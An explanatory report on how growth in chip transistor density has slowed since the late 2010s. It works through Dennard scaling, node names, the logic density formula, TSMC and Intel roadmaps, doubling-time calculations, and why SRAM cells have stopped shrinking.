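# The slowing of Moore's law and the gap between logic and memory density

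## What do Moore's law and chip density measure?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors wired together. The engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, described the trend in 1965, and the industry roughly kept to it for about half a century. Since the late 2010s, the density of the transistors that compute has grown more slowly than before, and the density of the cells that store data has grown more slowly still. People use the name "Moore's law" for at least three quantities, which no longer improve at the same pace, so how much the slowdown matters for computing, and for AI in particular, depends on which quantity they mean.

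### Moore's two forecasts

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, was writing mainly about cost. Putting more components on one chip spreads the price of the silicon and its package over more of them. But each added component can also fail, so a smaller share of chips work. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components. That number was about 50 in 1965. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make, and 65,000 by 1975, which amounts to a doubling every year. He had little data to support this projection. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes a line through five points, covering 1959 to 1964.

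The forecast held up anyway, and *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) breaks the growth into its sources. Since 1959 the component count of the most complex chips had risen roughly 65,000-fold. Chip area had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines accounted for a factor of about 32. Together those explain a factor of 640, leaving a factor of about 100. Moore credited the rest to clever device and circuit design, chiefly the removal of wasted space between components. The tightest layout of 1975, in a memory chip, left room for perhaps another factor of four from such design, so Moore predicted that the doubling would slow to every two years by the end of the decade.

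This version has lasted, but the popular figure of 18 months has a different origin. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes Moore attributing it to Dave House, an Intel colleague who was estimating computer performance and allowed for transistors getting faster as well as more numerous.

Moore's 1975 arithmetic also separates the number of components on a chip from their density, the number per square millimetre. Density rose about 3,200-fold in those 16 years, doubling every 1.4 years, while the number of components doubled every year. A manufacturer can get more transistors by making a bigger chip. According to The Chip Letter, the Intel 8080 processor of the 1970s covered 20 square millimetres and Apple's M1 Max covers 425, so the larger area alone would fit 21 times as many transistors of the same size.

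Cost per component is another quantity, and it falls only if density rises faster than the price of a finished square millimetre of silicon. Current definitions tend to blur this distinction. Intel's *Press Kit* describes transistor counts as doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", which combines count and cost. The Belgian research institute imec defines the law by count alone, and its *Is Moore's law dead?* adds that smaller no longer reliably means cheaper. In September 2022 the head of Nvidia said the law was dead and the head of Intel said it was alive and well, but they may have been talking about different quantities.

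### Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, shrinking a transistor also made it faster, and did so without making the chip hotter in principle. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out the rules with colleagues in 1974. Suppose a manufacturer divides every dimension of the transistor, and the voltages that drive it, by the same factor k. Then:

- k² times as many transistors fit on the same area;
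- each one switches k times faster;
- each switching event uses k³ times less energy, because that energy is proportional to capacitance (which falls by k) times the square of the voltage (which falls by k²).

When transistor dimensions and voltage both shrink by a factor of k, density rises by k², speed rises by k and the energy per switch falls by k³, so heat per square millimetre stays the same. With the industry's usual 30 percent shrink, density doubled, speed rose about 1.4 times and the energy per switch dropped to about a third. Moore had noted in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster at the same power per unit area. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that decades of growing transistor counts depended on this relation, since a chip that gained transistors without it would eventually melt.

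Chipmakers did not follow the rules exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 review by Horowitz, Alon and other engineers at Stanford, Intel and IBM, shows that they kept the supply voltage at 5 volts for four generations and began to lower it in step with feature size only in the 1990s. Designers also doubled clock frequency each generation, although faster transistors alone would have raised it only 1.4 times. As a result, power density rose about thirtyfold.

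Dennard scaling ended because voltages could not keep falling. A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage, but some current leaks through even below it, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered. The steepness of that growth depends on temperature, and shrinking the transistor does not change it. By Horowitz and colleagues' figures, lowering the threshold by 160 millivolts increases leakage a hundredfold. Past some point, lowering it further wastes more power than it saves. This also kept the supply voltage from falling much, because a transistor is slow when its supply voltage is close to its threshold. Horowitz and colleagues found that the supply voltage barely changed from the 130-nanometre generation onward, and The Chip Letter dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2006.

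At a fixed voltage, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of k while the number of transistors per area still rises by k², so each square millimetre gives off k times as much heat even at the same clock speed. Chipmakers therefore largely stopped raising clock speeds in the mid-2000s, more than a decade before density growth itself slowed. They kept shrinking transistors and used the extra ones to do more things at once. Two circuits at half speed can do the work of one at full speed for less energy, provided the task can be split in two.

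### Node names

Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing a process node and name it with a number that looks like a length, such as 130 nanometres, 7 nanometres, N2 or 18A. The number was originally a length, and *The Node Is Nonsense*, by the journalist Samuel K. Moore, traces how it stopped being one. Through the 1970s and 1980s, the node number was the length of a transistor's gate (the electrode that switches it), which was about the same as half the spacing of the finest wires (the half-pitch). Each generation cut this length by 30 percent, which halved the area of a given circuit. In the mid-1990s, manufacturers began shortening gates faster than other features, and transistors at the 130-nanometre node had 70-nanometre gates. By 2011, Intel's 22-nanometre node had 26-nanometre gates and a wire half-pitch of 40 nanometres.

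After that, the node names kept getting smaller. In *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, Mark Bohr, then Intel's director of process architecture, complained in 2017 that some companies, which he did not name, were advancing their node names with little or no gain in density. Intel has since adopted the practice. Its 18A node is named for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nanometres, but Semiconductor Engineering's *VLSI 2026* (2026) describes its finest metal wiring as a 32-nanometre process. The names also don't allow comparison between companies. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* (2026) cites estimates from the analysis firm TechInsights that put three rival nodes of the 2-nanometre class at between 231 and 313 million transistors per square millimetre.

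### How to compute logic density

Engineers build logic circuits from a library of ready-made blocks called standard cells, which sit side by side in rows of equal height. Three lengths determine the size of a cell. The gate pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next, and a cell is a small whole number of gate pitches wide. The metal pitch is the distance from one of the finest wires to the next. The cell height is the height of the row, which depends on the metal pitch and the number of wires that must cross the cell.

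Bohr proposed combining these into one number by averaging two common cells. The small one is a two-input NAND gate, which contains four transistors. The large one is a scan flip-flop, which holds one bit between clock ticks.

Logic density = 0.6 × (transistors in NAND ÷ area of NAND) + 0.4 × (transistors in flip-flop ÷ area of flip-flop)

WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* calculates this density for Intel's 10-nanometre node. The gate pitch is 54 nanometres, and the NAND cell is three pitches (162 nanometres) wide and 272 nanometres high. The cell holds four transistors, which gives 90.8 million transistors per square millimetre. The figure for the flip-flop is about 121 million. Their weighted average is about 103 million, close to the 100.8 million that Intel reported.

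The cell height deserves attention because much of the recent progress has come from there. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* (2025) lists the dimensions of 18A beside those of its predecessor, Intel 3:

| | Intel 3 | Intel 18A |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 50 nm | 50 nm |
| Finest metal pitch | 30 nm | 32 nm |
| Cell height (dense library) | 210 nm | 160 nm |
| Gate pitch × cell height | 10,500 nm² | 8,000 nm² |

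Neither the gate pitch nor the metal pitch shrank, and an older measure, the product of the two, would show density falling by about 6 percent. But the cells are shorter, partly because Intel moved the power wiring to the back of the chip, and the last row implies a 1.31-fold gain in density. That agrees with the 1.3-fold gain in chip density that Intel (2026) advertises.

Bohr worked at Intel and had a stake in how density was measured. WikiChip Fuse pointed out that Intel's node was strong in complex logic but considerably behind its competitors in on-chip memory, which his formula leaves out. Bohr did ask manufacturers to publish the size of their memory cells alongside the formula's result. The formula also assumes a surface completely filled with cells, which no real chip has. According to WikiChip's *MTr/mm²*, designers have to space out the parts that run hot, and the figure excludes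 analog circuits. Dividing a chip's total transistor count by its area is no better, because memory cells pack more tightly than logic and make a chip with a lot of memory look denser than its logic is.

### SRAM, DRAM and HBM

Static random-access memory (SRAM) is the memory on the processor chip. Each bit usually takes six transistors, which together hold one of two stable states while the power is on. The same process makes SRAM and logic, so designers can put SRAM next to the circuits that use it. It is mostly used for caches, which are small stores for data that the processor will soon need again. *Scaling DRAM Technology to Meet Future Demands* (Woo, Elsasser and Song, 2025) gives a cache's response time as 1 to 100 clock cycles and its bandwidth as tens of terabytes per second. In an AI accelerator, a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, SRAM shares the silicon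 with the arithmetic units, so more SRAM leaves less area for them.

DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, is a computer's main memory. It stores each bit as charge on a capacitor, which is accessed through a single transistor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to read and rewrite every cell at regular intervals. Manufacturers generally make DRAM on separate chips, using a different process. *Memory*, a research page from TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, describes DRAM as about ten times slower than SRAM. But DRAM is far more compact. Samuel K. Moore cites a 2018 Samsung DRAM with 200 million cells per square millimetre, compared with the equivalent of about 48 million for the densest SRAM at the time.

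High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same memory cell as other DRAM but arranges the chips differently. Manufacturers stack several DRAM chips on a base chip, run vertical connections through the stack, and place it beside the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring. The short distance leaves room for thousands of connections. A single HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines and moves up to 2 terabytes per second, by Woo and colleagues' figures, whereas eight ordinary server memory modules together deliver a little over 400 gigabytes per second. An AI accelerator typically has several stacks around its processor, and they hold most of the model it is running. Stacking puts more bits above each square millimetre of the package, but it doesn't change the density of each layer, and it makes manufacturing harder and more expensive.

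### Bitcells and macros

Published figures for memory density use two measures that are easy to confuse. Bitcell area is the size of the circuit that stores one bit. Macro density is the number of megabits per square millimetre in a complete memory block, including the circuits that select, read and write the cells. TSMC's N2 node has an SRAM bitcell of 0.021 square micrometres, so a square millimetre filled entirely with cells would hold 47.6 megabits. The macro that TSMC built from these cells holds 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, so the cells fill about four-fifths of its area. In DRAM, cells fill a smaller share, around half of the chip according to Woo and colleagues. A manufacturer can therefore raise macro density by shrinking the surrounding circuits without shrinking the cell, so a reported increase in memory density may not mean that the cells are smaller.

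### Doubling times

Manufacturers report progress as a gain per generation, and generations differ in length. A doubling time puts them on one scale. If a quantity grows by a factor g every t years, it doubles after T years, where g raised to the power T/t equals 2. Taking logarithms gives

T = t · ln 2 / ln g

If density grows 1.3-fold every 2.5 years, its doubling time is T = 2.5 × 0.693 / 0.262, or about 6.6 years. At that rate, density grows 2.9-fold in a decade, compared with 32-fold if it doubled every two years.

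When g is close to 1, a small change in g changes the calculated doubling time a lot. A company that rounds its gain to 1.3 may have achieved anything from 1.25 to 1.35. Over 2.5 years, a gain of 1.25 gives a doubling time of 7.8 years, and a gain of 1.35 gives 5.8 years.

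## Have gains in logic density and speed slowed since the late 2010s?

Between 2015 and 2020, TSMC's logic density doubled about every two years. Since then the pace has slowed to one doubling in almost six years, and the company's plans for its next full node, due in 2028, imply one in about nine. These figures come from TSMC's own claims, which are more likely to overstate its progress than understate it. So gains have slowed, but the size of the slowdown depends heavily on the starting year, the manufacturer, and whether the measure covers the logic cells or the whole chip.

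### The record since 2015

The table lists TSMC's main nodes since N7 and two of Intel's. Each gain is the manufacturer's claim relative to the earlier node in the third column, unless marked as calculated.

| Node | Volume production | Compared with | Logic density | Whole-chip density | Speed at equal power | Doubling time of logic density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 2018 | N16 (2015) | 3× | – | 30% | 1.9 years |
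| Intel 10 nm | 2019 | Intel 14 nm (2014) | 2.7× | – | – | 3.5 years |
| TSMC N5 | 2020 | N7 | 1.84× | 1.5× (calculated) | 15% | 2.3 years |
| TSMC N3B | end of 2022 | N5 | 1.7× | 1.4× (calculated) | 10–15% | 3.4 years |
| TSMC N3E | late 2023 | N5 | 1.6× | 1.3× | 18% | 5.0 years |
| TSMC N2 | late 2025 | N3E | 1.2× | 1.15× | 15% | 7.6 years |
| Intel 18A | 2025 | Intel 3 | 1.3× (calculated) | 1.3× | – | – |
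| TSMC A14 | 2028 (planned) | N2 | 1.23× | 1.2× | 10–15% | about 9 years |

Most of the TSMC entries up to N3B come from *TSMC Roadmap Update* (Shilov, 2022), which collects the company's announcements and production dates. The gains for N7 and N2 come from TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI*, and the exact figure for N5 comes from TSMC's *Logic*, a page of paper abstracts. The last column shows the result of applying the doubling-time formula to each gain and the time between the two nodes.

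The gain in logic density per node shrank from 1.84-fold at N5 to about 1.2-fold at N2, and the time between nodes grew. According to Shilov, TSMC used to release a new node every 18 to 24 months, but it took about two and a half years to get from N5 to N3 and planned to take about three more to reach N2. Going from N5 to N2 took 5.4 years and multiplied logic density by 1.92 (1.6 at N3 times 1.2 at N2), which gives a doubling time of 5.7 years.

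The whole-chip column covers memory and analog circuits (those that handle continuous signals, for example to communicate with other chips) as well as logic. Memory and analog circuits shrink less than logic does, so TSMC also quotes a figure for a standard mixture, which Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) gives as 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog. For N3E, logic became 1.6 times denser while SRAM and analog hardly changed, so the average is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.3, the same figure that SemiWiki, a trade site, reports from a TSMC briefing. The same calculation gives about 1.5 for N5, using the figures of James, a contributing editor at Semiconductor Digest, who put SRAM at 0.75 and analog at 0.85 of their former area.

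By this measure, density has grown very slowly since 2020. N3E and N2 together raised whole-chip density by a factor of 1.5 over 5.4 years, a doubling time of more than nine years. Many chips gain less than the standard mixture because a larger share of their area is memory. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Process Technology* used a rule of thumb of 70 percent SRAM and 30 percent logic, and estimated that such a chip would shrink by at most about 26 percent from N5 to N3. TSMC later revealed that its SRAM had barely shrunk. With the final figures, the same chip would shrink by about 16 percent on N3B and 11 percent on N3E.

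### N3's two versions and the plans for A14

TSMC made two 3-nanometre nodes, and the first did not go well. The original N3, now called N3B, had a gate pitch of 45 nanometres, the tightest any foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs) had reported, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023). It needed about 25 layers printed with extreme ultraviolet light, nearly 80 percent more than N5, and printing these layers is the most expensive step in chipmaking. For N3E, which became the version for most customers, TSMC widened the gate pitch to 48 nanometres, gave up some density, and cut the number of these layers to about 19.

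Sources disagree about whether N3 was late. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, wrote that problems with N3 made TSMC miss its usual two-year cycle. Semiconductor Engineering wrote that N3 had not slipped, and that TSMC had always scheduled it for the second half of 2022, on a slightly longer development cycle than before. TSMC met that schedule by two days, holding its ceremony for the start of volume production on 29 December 2022. The dispute matters little for the pace of density growth, because a longer schedule slows growth as much as a delay does.

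TSMC is due to give the first detailed account of its A14 process on 14 December 2026 at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), a leading conference on transistor technology. *TSMC, 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁* (권, 2026) reports the main figures from the paper's abstract. A14 has about 20 percent higher chip density than N2, and it either runs 10 to 15 percent faster at the same power or uses 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. TSMC aims for volume production in 2028, after trial production in 2027, according to *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* (Chen, 2026), which covers the company's July earnings call.

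Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* (2025) reports that when TSMC announced A14 in April 2025, its deputy chief operating officer Kevin Zhang put the gain in logic density over N2 at 1.23-fold. That gain implies a doubling time of between seven and a half and ten and a half years, depending on the month of 2028 in which production begins. Whole-chip density rises almost as much, partly because A14 also has a smaller SRAM cell. As a result, it grows at about the same slow rate from N2 to A14 as it did from N3E to N2, doubling roughly every ten years, so on this measure growth has stopped slowing.

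The variants that TSMC sells between full nodes add very little to the progress shown in the table. A16, which adds power wiring on the back of the chip for AI and other data-centre processors, offers 8 to 10 percent more chip density than N2P, a faster version of N2, according to the VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026). The Tipsheet gives the fourth quarter of 2026 for mass production, but Tom's Hardware quotes Zhang as expecting volume production to begin in 2027. The N2U variant adds 2 to 3 percent to logic density. A13, planned for 2029, shrinks every dimension of A14 by about 3 percent, which yields 6 percent more transistors per area. The total gain from N2 to A13 is 1.3-fold in about four years, so the doubling time is still about ten years when the small steps are counted.

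### Intel's 10-nanometre delay

Intel ran into trouble earlier than TSMC. For decades it had introduced a node about every two years, and it began selling 14-nanometre processors in 2014, so the 10-nanometre node was due around 2016. In July 2015 the company postponed it to the second half of 2017. Brian Krzanich, then chief executive, cited Moore's 1975 revision as a precedent for a change of pace. In 2018 Intel shipped a single low-end 10-nanometre laptop processor in small numbers, and it didn't ship 10-nanometre chips in volume until 2019.

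Intel wanted the new node to have 2.7 times the logic density of its 14-nanometre node, more than the usual doubling. The machines for extreme ultraviolet light were not ready, so Intel printed the finest patterns in several passes. Each pass adds cost and another chance of misalignment, and for years too few of the chips worked. If the node had arrived on time in 2016, Intel's density would have grown at a rate of one doubling every 1.4 years, but it arrived in 2019, which slowed the rate to one doubling every 3.5 years.

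Intel's next node, its 7-nanometre process, was also delayed. SemiWiki's review of TSMC's N5 expected it in 2021. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Dishes on 5nm and 3nm Process Nodes, Introduces 3DFabric Tech* already put it in late 2022 or early 2023. Intel renamed the node Intel 4 and sold the first processors made on it in December 2023.

Intel's trouble is weak evidence of a physical limit, because TSMC reached a similar density with N7 a year earlier. It looks more like one company's bad bet. But TSMC, which had overtaken Intel, had a milder case of the same problem when it retreated from N3B to N3E. Intel has not made up the lost time. The product of its published gate pitch and cell height fell from 14,688 square nanometres at the 10-nanometre node to 8,000 at 18A, a 1.84-fold gain in density over six years, which is a doubling time of almost seven years. TechInsights' estimates, which put every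 2-nanometre-class node at 231 million transistors per square millimetre or more, would imply a doubling time of about five years.

Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, compares the three rival nodes of that class. TSMC's N2 is well ahead in density, followed by Intel's 18A and then Samsung's node. 18A is probably the fastest. Jones had to estimate Intel's pitches, so the density ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

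### Densities of finished chips

Claims about a node describe cells in a library, and a buyer gets a chip. Dividing a chip's transistor count by its area avoids relying on the foundry's arithmetic, though the result still varies with the amount of memory. Apple's phone processors are convenient for this, because Apple usually adopts TSMC's new nodes first and the chips serve the same purpose every year. (Apple's A14 chip of 2020 has nothing to do with TSMC's A14 node.)

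| Apple chip | Year | TSMC node | Transistors | Area | Transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | 2016 | N16 | 3.3 billion | 125 mm² | 26 million |
| A12 | 2018 | N7 | 6.9 billion | 83 mm² | 83 million |
| A14 | 2020 | N5 | 11.8 billion | 88 mm² | 134 million |
| A17 Pro | 2023 | N3B | 19 billion | 104 mm² | 183 million |

From Apple's A10 to its A12, density rose 3.1-fold, as TSMC had claimed for N7. From the A12 to the A14 it rose 1.6-fold, less than the 1.84 TSMC claimed for logic and close to the 1.5 calculated for a mixed chip. From the A14 to the A17 Pro it rose 1.37-fold, compared with TSMC's claim of 1.7 for logic and a calculated whole-chip figure of 1.4. TSMC's logic claims therefore predicted the density gains of real chips well in 2018 but poorly by 2023, because the rest of the chip had almost stopped shrinking. The density of Apple's chips doubled every 1.7 years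 from 2016 to 2020, but over the next three years it grew at a rate that would take 6.7 years to double it.

Independent estimates in Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law* also cast doubt on TSMC's reported density gains. They put N7 at 91.2 million transistors per square millimetre and N5 at 138.2 million, a 1.5-fold gain in pure logic density, compared with the 1.84-fold gain TSMC reports. If the estimates are right, the last large density gain before the slowdown was smaller than TSMC reported. TSMC also discloses less than it used to. Jones complains that its N2 paper gave no pitches or SRAM cell size, only graphs of relative performance without real units.

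### A fifty-year trend and its last five years

An analysis from late 2021 used the densities of finished chips to argue that there was no slowdown. It plotted the densest chips over 50 years and found a doubling every 2.5 years, with little deviation. The end points match that rate. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,250 transistors on 12 square millimetres, or 188 per square millimetre. The latest chip was Apple's M1 of 2020, made on N5. A larger version, the M1 Max, has 57 billion transistors on 425 square millimetres, or 134 million per square millimetre, and the basic M1 is about as dense. Density therefore rose roughly 710,000-fold in 49 years, which is one doubling every 2.5 years.

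The 2021 analysis also pointed out that engineers had wrongly predicted the end of the trend many times. Such predictions were already an industry joke around 2000, and density then rose about 300-fold. The obstacles engineers had named were real, and some did hurt performance, but manufacturers found ways around them and the density trend hardly changed. A new prediction that the trend will end therefore needs a better reason behind it than the earlier ones had.

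A follow-up by the same author four years later found that the densest chips on sale were only about 35 percent denser than the M1. The A17 Pro's 37 percent gain supports this. On the old trend, density should have quadrupled in the five years after the M1. But the follow-up noted that chips had often fallen below the trend shortly before a major node arrived, and that N2 had just entered production, with no chips on the market yet. It concluded that the evidence did not settle whether Moore's law was in trouble, but favoured the view that it was.

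Node timing can explain only a small part of the shortfall. Density jumps when a new node arrives every few years, so a measurement taken just before a jump understates progress. But TSMC's whole-chip gains for N3E, N2 and A14 multiply to only 1.8, which would take the M1's density from 134 million to about 240 million by 2028. The 2.5-year trend would require about 1,230 million. One unusually good node could not close that fivefold gap, and TSMC's roadmap to 2029 does not include such a node.

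Past false alarms are a good reason to distrust forecasts that Moore's law will suddenly end, but they are much weaker evidence against a slowdown that has already happened. The pessimists of 2000 were extrapolating from problems in the laboratory. The case for a slowdown today is based on chips that people can buy and on nodes whose makers have a strong incentive to advertise the largest gains they can.

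### Shorter cells instead of finer pitches

A better objection is that manufacturers have turned to shorter cells for much of the recent gain in density, as Intel did with 18A, so anyone who tracks only the pitches will miss some progress and conclude that density has stopped improving.

TSMC's N3E also gets most of its density gain over N5 from shorter cells. WikiChip Fuse calculates that density rose by a factor of 1.56, to 215.6 million transistors per square millimetre. The gate pitch is 0.94 times that of N5, which accounts for a factor of only 1.06, and the shorter cells account for the remaining factor of about 1.47. Engineers call this approach design-technology co-optimisation because they change the circuit layout and the manufacturing process together.

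The same shift appears in the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), a forecast that engineers from many companies compile. An earlier edition predicted a half-pitch of 8 nanometres for the finest wires in 2028. A later edition moves this to 2033, with 7 nanometres to follow a year later. A half-pitch of 8 nanometres is a pitch of 16, which is 30 percent smaller than N3E's minimum metal pitch of 23. A reduction of that size used to take one generation, or about two years. On the new schedule, it takes ten years from N3E.

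According to the roadmap, pitch scaling may be slowing because of co-optimisation and advanced packaging, which joins several chips closely together. It gives power wiring on the back of the chip as an example. On this reading, the delay is partly a choice, since manufacturers have found cheaper ways to get the same density and are postponing the harder work of shrinking the pitch. Manufacturers used a similar workaround when extreme ultraviolet machines arrived years late, printing each layer in several passes to continue scaling.

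A Tom's Hardware report gives some support to the idea that TSMC has options left. The company plans no node through 2029 that needs High-NA machines, the next generation of extreme ultraviolet equipment, which can print finer lines but are very expensive. Zhang said TSMC could still "harvest the benefit" of its current machines.

Shorter cells and new layouts have kept density growing, as this objection holds, but not at the old rate. The logic densities in the table already include these contributions, and they still rise by a factor of about 1.2 per node. Cell height can also shrink only so far, because each cell needs room for its transistors and the wires that cross it. If the pitches stay nearly fixed, every cut in height makes the next one harder.

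The figure of 215.6 million applies to N3E's compact library. WikiChip Fuse puts the node's high-performance cells, which are taller and have a wider gate pitch, at 124 million, so a designer who needs the fastest circuits may get little more than half the advertised density.

### Speed gains per node

Speed gains have slowed less than density gains since the late 2010s, but they had already slowed before then. The 1.4-fold gains per generation of Dennard scaling had ended long before. TSMC claimed that N7 was 30 percent faster than N16 at equal power, but the short-lived 10-nanometre node came between them. Each major step since N7 has increased speed by 10 to 18 percent.

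Spread over the years between nodes, the claimed speed gains average about 9 percent a year up to N7, 5 to 7 percent from N5 to N2, and 4 to 5 percent for A14. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, reports a newer and slightly higher claim for A14, a 14 percent gain over N2P for designs that use a set of special fast cells. N2P is itself 5 percent faster than N2. The claimed gains from N16 to N2 multiply to a factor of two in ten years, while five generations at Dennard's factor of 1.4 would have given more than a factor of five.

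The speed figures deserve some caution. Jones noticed that a TSMC graph showed a 55 percent improvement in power efficiency from N3 to N2, although the company had announced 30 percent. Jones also noticed that the graph was missing from the final version of the paper. Jones had no explanation for the difference, but part of it may be a matter of definition, since a chip that does the same work with 30 percent less power does 43 percent more work per watt.

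Designers can use a new process to cut power instead of raising speed, and slower density growth then helps limit heat. At N5, logic became 1.84 times denser while each circuit used 30 percent less power at the same speed, so a square millimetre of logic gave off almost 30 percent more heat. At N2, logic is 1.2 times denser and each circuit again uses about 30 percent less power, so heat per square millimetre falls by about 16 percent. The gains at A14 are similar. For now, this reduction in heat leaves room for higher clock speeds or for stacking chips.

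### Starting years and measures

The contrast between a doubling in two years and a doubling in six depends a good deal on when the first period begins. Stratechery has a table of TSMC densities going back to 2004, though it cautions that the older figures are only approximate. TSMC's density doubled every 3.0 years from 2004 to 2020, but the pace varied within that span. The doubling time was 5.0 years from 2011 to 2015, then fell to 2.2 years. Starting the first period in 2015 therefore gives the fastest possible baseline and leaves out a slowdown that would have looked like a collapse at the time.

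Some of that burst also came from TSMC catching up with Intel. Intel's 14-nanometre node of 2014 had about 37 million transistors per square millimetre, clearly more than TSMC's first 16-nanometre node a year later. The density of the densest node from either company doubled every 3.2 years between 2014 and 2020.

| Measure | Earlier period | Doubling time | Later period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
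| TSMC logic density, company claims | 2015–2020 | 2.0 years | 2020–2025 | 5.7 years |
| TSMC logic density, independent estimates | 2015–2020 | 2.2 years | 2020–2025 | 6.0 years |
| The same, from an earlier start | 2004–2020 | 3.0 years | 2020–2025 | 6.0 years |
| Densest logic from Intel or TSMC | 2014–2020 | 3.2 years | 2020–2025 | 6.0 years |
| Apple phone chips, transistors per area | 2016–2020 | 1.7 years | 2020–2023 | 6.7 years |
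| Nvidia's largest AI processor, total transistors | 2016–2020 | 2.2 years | 2020–2026 | 2.3 years |

The independent estimates end with N3E, so the figures for 2025 add TSMC's claimed gain of 1.2 for N2.

Every density measure in the table shows a slowdown after 2020. The measures give fairly similar growth rates after that year but different rates before it. Growth in logic density has fallen to about half its earlier rate if the baseline is 2004 to 2020 or the best node from either company, and to about a third if the baseline is TSMC's growth from 2015. Half is the fairer estimate because the longer baseline includes both the slow stretch and the recovery from it.

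TSMC's recovery from an earlier pause is the best reason for some doubt about the slowdown. The pause of 2011 to 2015 left the company a factor of 1.7 below a 2.5-year trend, and the next two nodes closed much of that gap. The current pause is longer and has left TSMC further below the trend, and nothing the company has announced up to 2029 would reverse it.

The last row uses Moore's own measure, the number of transistors in one product. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 had 15.3 billion, its A100 of 2020 had 54.2 billion, and Rubin, its accelerator of 2026, has 336 billion. By this measure, Moore's law has hardly slowed. Nvidia achieved the increase partly by using more silicon. Rubin joins two processor dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print, and adds two smaller dies for input and output.

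## Why has on-chip memory shrunk less than logic?

TSMC's smallest SRAM cell covered 0.021 square micrometres on N5 in 2020 and still covers 0.021 on N2, although the company's logic density nearly doubled between those nodes. SRAM uses the same kind of transistors as logic but is harder to shrink, because an SRAM cell works only if its six transistors have the right strengths relative to one another, and random differences between transistors increase as they get smaller. Much of logic's recent progress also came from removing spare layout space that the SRAM cell never had.

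### The six-transistor cell

Four of the six transistors in an SRAM cell form two inverters. An inverter puts out a low voltage when its input is high, and a high voltage when its input is low. It has a pull-up transistor, which connects the output to the supply voltage, and a pull-down transistor, which connects it to ground. Each inverter's output is the other's input, so one side of the cell stays high and the other low as long as the power is on. Which side is high determines whether the bit is a 1 or a 0.

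The other two are access transistors. Each links one side of the cell to a bitline, a wire that all the cells in a column share. Another wire, the wordline, switches on the access transistors of a whole row.

Before a read, the memory charges both bitlines to the supply voltage. The wordline then switches on the access transistors, and current flows from the bitline on the low side of the cell through the access transistor and the pull-down transistor to ground. The voltage of that bitline drops slightly, and a sense amplifier at the end of the column detects which bitline dropped. But the same current raises the voltage on the low side of the cell. If it rises past the point where the opposite inverter switches, the cell flips and loses its bit. To prevent this, the pull-down transistor has to be able to conduct more current than the access transistor.

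A write uses the same access transistors to flip the cell on purpose. The memory pulls one bitline to ground, and the access transistor must pull the high side of the cell low while the pull-up transistor still connects that side to the supply. The write succeeds only if the access transistor is stronger than the pull-up.

So the access transistor has to be weaker than one neighbour and stronger than the other, with little room in between. In *OpenYield*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) simulate entire memory arrays to find out how often cells fail. They report that a cell typically fails a read or a write once it tolerates less than 50 millivolts of electrical noise, and that a 30-millivolt shift in one transistor's threshold voltage can make a marginal cell fail.

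### Random variation between transistors

Shifts of that size happen by chance. Shen and colleagues note that a 20-nanometre transistor has only about 100 dopant atoms (impurities that help set the threshold voltage) in its channel, so a few more or fewer noticeably change that voltage.

The effect grows as transistors shrink, and a short calculation gives the rate. Suppose random charges lie scattered over the channel, n of them per unit of area on average. A channel of width W and length L then has about n × W × L of them, and by the statistics of random counts this number varies by its own square root. The threshold voltage depends on the charge per area, so its spread is proportional to √(nWL) ÷ WL, which equals √n ÷ √(WL). Engineers know this as Pelgrom's law:

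σ = A ÷ √(W × L)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the threshold voltage and A is a constant of the manufacturing process. *Static and Dynamic Oxide-Trapped-Charge-Induced Variability in Nanoscale CMOS Circuits* (2019) derives the same relation for charges trapped in a transistor's insulating layer. Fin transistors have almost no dopants in the channel, but they show a similar spread for other reasons, such as the random grain of the gate metal.

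Shen and colleagues put A at 2 to 4 millivolt-micrometres in modern processes. At the lower value, the standard deviation is 20 millivolts for a transistor 200 nanometres wide and 50 nanometres long (√(W × L) = 0.1 micrometres). If both dimensions shrink by 30 percent, as they used to in each generation, the standard deviation rises to 29 millivolts.

Memories contain so many cells that rare deviations matter. If each cell fails with probability p, a block of a million cells works with probability (1 − p)^1,000,000, or roughly e^(−1,000,000p). For 90 percent of blocks to work, p must be below about one in ten million. If failure depends on a single normally distributed quantity, each cell must tolerate a value 5.2 standard deviations from the mean, which is 104 millivolts before the shrink in the example and 149 after it. Spare rows can replace a few bad cells, which relaxes the requirement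 somewhat, but real memories also have far more than a million cells. Jones reports that TSMC's 256-megabit test memories on N2 had an average yield above 80 percent. Without any repair, that yield would require fewer than one failure per billion cells.

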